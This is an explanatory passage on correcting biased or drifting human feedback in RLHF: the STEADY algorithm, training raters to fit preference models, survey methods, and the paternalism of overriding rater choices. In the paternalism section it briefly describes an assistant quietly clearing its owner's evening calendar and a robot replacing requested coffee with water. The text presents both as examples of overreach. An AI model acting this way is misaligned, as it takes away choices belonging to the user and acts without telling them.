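Numerical feedback is therefore less repeatable than "good" or "bad" only if small differences count as disagreement. It also took no longer to give, as the average session lasted about half an hour in both groups.

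Workers' standards also drifted. The robot did exactly the same things in the first and second halves, but the average rating changed noticeably for 74 of the 90 workers, and rose for 48 of them. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 workers who gave numbers and 15 of the 45 who chose "good" or "bad".

STEADY sorts each trainer's ratings into a positive group and a negative one. It first labels the first 20 ratings positive if they are above that trainer's average and negative otherwise. It then puts each new rating into whichever group leaves the two groups' averages further apart. Suppose a generous trainer's positive ratings so far are 8, 9 and 10, which average 9, and the negative ones are 3, 4 and 5, which average 4. Adding a new rating of 6 to the positive group would leave the averages 4.25 apart, while adding it to the negative group would leave them 4.5 apart,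 so the 6 counts as criticism. For a strict trainer whose groups are 5, 6, 7 and 0, 1, 2, the same 6 counts as praise.

The algorithm also weights each rating. A positive rating counts more if it is above the centre of its group and less if it is close to the negative group. When a rating could belong to either group, STEADY moves the lowest positive rating and the highest negative rating across to separate the groups more clearly.

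To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot, where scores could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored on average 4.22 points more than agents trained on "good" and "bad", and 5.12 points more than agents trained on the numbers with 5 subtracted. Both differences were statistically significant.

It is less clear that STEADY performed best because it corrected for drift. Another method in the test also adjusted to changing standards, by comparing each rating with the average of the last 20, and it scored 6.07 points lower than STEADY. That method kept only a positive or negative label, so STEADY's weights may explain much of its advantage. The workers rated recordings, so they never saw the robot respond to their feedback, and different people gave the two types of rating.

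STEADY assumes that some of the behaviour was bad, so if a robot does well from the start and earns only 8s, 9s and 10s, the algorithm will count the 8s as criticism. It mostly preserves the trainer's own ranking, so it overrides trainers much less than a judge does, but it also can't correct their mistaken opinions. A worker who consistently gives a wrong move 9 out of 10 will still teach the robot to make that move.

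### Teaching people to judge as the algorithm expects

A developer can also leave the algorithm alone and change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where participants compared short routes driven by a delivery vehicle in a game. Participants first learned how the game scored a route. The researchers then tried to make participants' choices follow either partial return, the points earned along the route, or regret, the points lost through poor decisions.

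| What the researchers changed | Participants per group | Choices moved towards partial return | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then used another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

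Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told participants to use them. But calculating them requires the very reward the system is trying to learn, so this method is only a proof of concept, while training and rewording are practical.

People who learned to calculate regret did not carry the skill over to a new game. They reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than people who had learned to add up points, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them out. Training also had less room to help, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

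The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant change was towards regret. A developer therefore has to test a new question on people before relying on it, much as Cederborg and colleagues found when they told volunteers how an agent would interpret silence.

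Training people to give feedback that fits the algorithm's assumptions doesn't always improve the learned reward. People trained to judge by partial return made choices that fitted that model more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good behaviour less often than rewards learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a unique reward from comparisons of partial return. Training people to judge by regret did improve the learned rewards.

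The researchers describe their approach as changing how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The experiments can't really test this, because the researchers told participants what to value. A person judging a chatbot has their own opinions, and a question about immediate outcomes may miss some of them.

The paper gives the example of a lottery ticket that costs £2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning £1 million. Someone asked to compare outcomes will prefer the clip where the ticket wins, while someone asked to compare decisions will prefer the clip where the person keeps the £2, because the ticket is worth only £1 on average. Neither answer is a mistake, and the researchers suggest collecting both kinds of comparison because together they contain more information than either does alone.

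### Feedback as a survey

If the wording of a question can change people's answers, collecting feedback is partly survey design. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation. It gathers opinions from a group of people and also determines what a model may say. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that few AI researchers have any training in data collection, which survey researchers have studied at length.

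D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF falls short of survey standards in several respects. One is construct validity, which means that a question measures what it is supposed to. Raters asked to choose the more helpful answer may instead choose the longer one. Another is defining the population. Pollsters have to say whether a sample represents voters, customers or everyone in a country, but RLHF comparisons may come from whoever accepted the work.

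When developers combine raters' answers, treating the minority's labels as noise can also hide a real difference in what people want. Suppose 60% of labels favour a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the blunt answer a reward 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same whether every rater slightly preferred bluntness or 60% of them always wanted it and 40% could not stand it. One style might suit everybody reasonably well in the first case, but in the second the assistant should probably ask users which style they want.

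Developers also influence raters' opinions before anyone gives them. According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, raters receive instructions on what counts as good behaviour, and the process filters out disagreements or merges them into one signal. Raters can add their own agenda. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train a system sometimes set aside their own judgement because they wanted the system to learn certain norms. A rater who would personally enjoy a cruel joke might still mark it down to stop a chatbot telling it to others. An algorithm that "corrected" this answer to match the rater's private taste would misread the rater's intention.

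Survey methods can show where a process falls short, but D'Alonzo and colleagues don't measure how much a model would improve if developers used these methods. Their evidence includes a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. They conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose values a model reflects. Better disclosure would let people see who chose the raters and what instructions the raters received, though it would not remove bias from the answers.

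### Who decides what counts as an error

Correcting feedback can be paternalistic because it replaces a person's choice with what someone else considers better. Horter and colleagues accept that their method risks this, since a language model can discount what a person explicitly chose. They defend it by saying they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. They add that a language model trained on biased choices can pass those biases on to its users.

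The first argument works well for the Linda problem, because probability theory gives a right answer. It works less well for another bias they tested, the sunk cost fallacy, which is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Someone who sits through a dull film may be making this mistake, or may value finishing what they start. Psychologists can show that people behave this way, but they can't determine whether a particular person would want to change.

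Even choosing which biases to list requires judgment. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping because they classed it as a social bias, not a cognitive one. Another team could reasonably have included it, and its model would then have learned different rewards from the same labels.

Their second argument depends on who will use the model. When a rater answers a medical question incorrectly, the error harms future users, and the rater has no special right to have it copied. Correcting the rater is then closer to editing an encyclopaedia than to interfering in someone's life. But if the owner of a personal assistant repeatedly chooses to work late, the owner bears most of the consequences. An assistant that treats this as short-sightedness and quietly clears the evening calendar takes away a choice that belonged to the owner.

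According to a summary by Horter and colleagues, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (2026), by the same four researchers, found that people under some circumstances prefer a machine to follow the intent behind their words. This gives limited support for reinterpreting feedback. Someone who asks for "the red mug" when the only mug is orange will probably be glad to get the orange one, because the robot has filled a gap in the instruction. The same person may object if they ask for coffee and the robot, having concluded that they want to sleep better, overrides that clear instruction and brings water.

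Taking all feedback at face value also involves a judgment, because a developer who refuses to decide which choices are mistakes in effect assumes that none are.

### Asking the trainer

One way to correct biased feedback is to let trainers decide which of their own reactions were mistakes. Under Cederborg and Oudeyer's idea of informed preferences, a reaction is a mistake if the trainer would take it back after learning the relevant facts. For example, a designer could show the trainer who keeps a robot off safe tiles that the robot doesn't slip there. If the trainer then changes their mind, they had a false belief, but if they still prefer the carpet, they may have a reason the designer didn't know about.

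*Distill* (2026) describes an interface built on this principle. People tell a hospital robot what to do in ordinary language, and the interface then helps them clarify what they need, including which outcomes matter most. In one version of the study, the researchers gave participants the goal of making sure that a patient had ibuprofen and a doctor had an X-ray file. Because the researchers knew the intended outcome, they could check whether the interface led people to express it. In another version, participants chose their own goals, which is more realistic but gives researchers nothing definite to check the result against.

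Asking trainers about every comparison would double the work, but a bias detector could decide which ones to ask about. In the earlier example with 10% biased choices, it would send 260 of 1,000 comparisons back to the people who made them. Of these, 180 would have been flagged wrongly, and the trainers could confirm those choices, whereas automatic correction would have discounted them. The detector would still miss 20 biased choices.

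Asking raters to look again can catch a slip or a misread question, but a rater who doesn't understand why the Linda answer is wrong will probably repeat it. Explaining why the answer may be wrong could help. But small changes in wording can alter people's choices, so the system could also talk raters into an answer they don't really hold, particularly if it is more fluent than they are.

A fairer question would present the case for both answers, avoid revealing which one the system favours and let people say that they can't tell. The developer could also show half the raters the explanation and the other half a neutral request to check their answer. If many more people change their minds after the explanation, they either learned something from it or felt pressured by it. Asking the same people again a week later, without the explanation, would help distinguish the two, because pressure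 is more likely to wear off than understanding.

Developers can't always ask raters what they meant. The raters may have moved on to other jobs, or the developer may be reusing an old dataset without knowing who labeled it. The developer could then keep the original label, record the suspected bias beside it, and train one model with the correction and one without. Comparing the two would show which answers depend on treating the rater's choice as a mistake, and people affected by those answers could say which they prefer.
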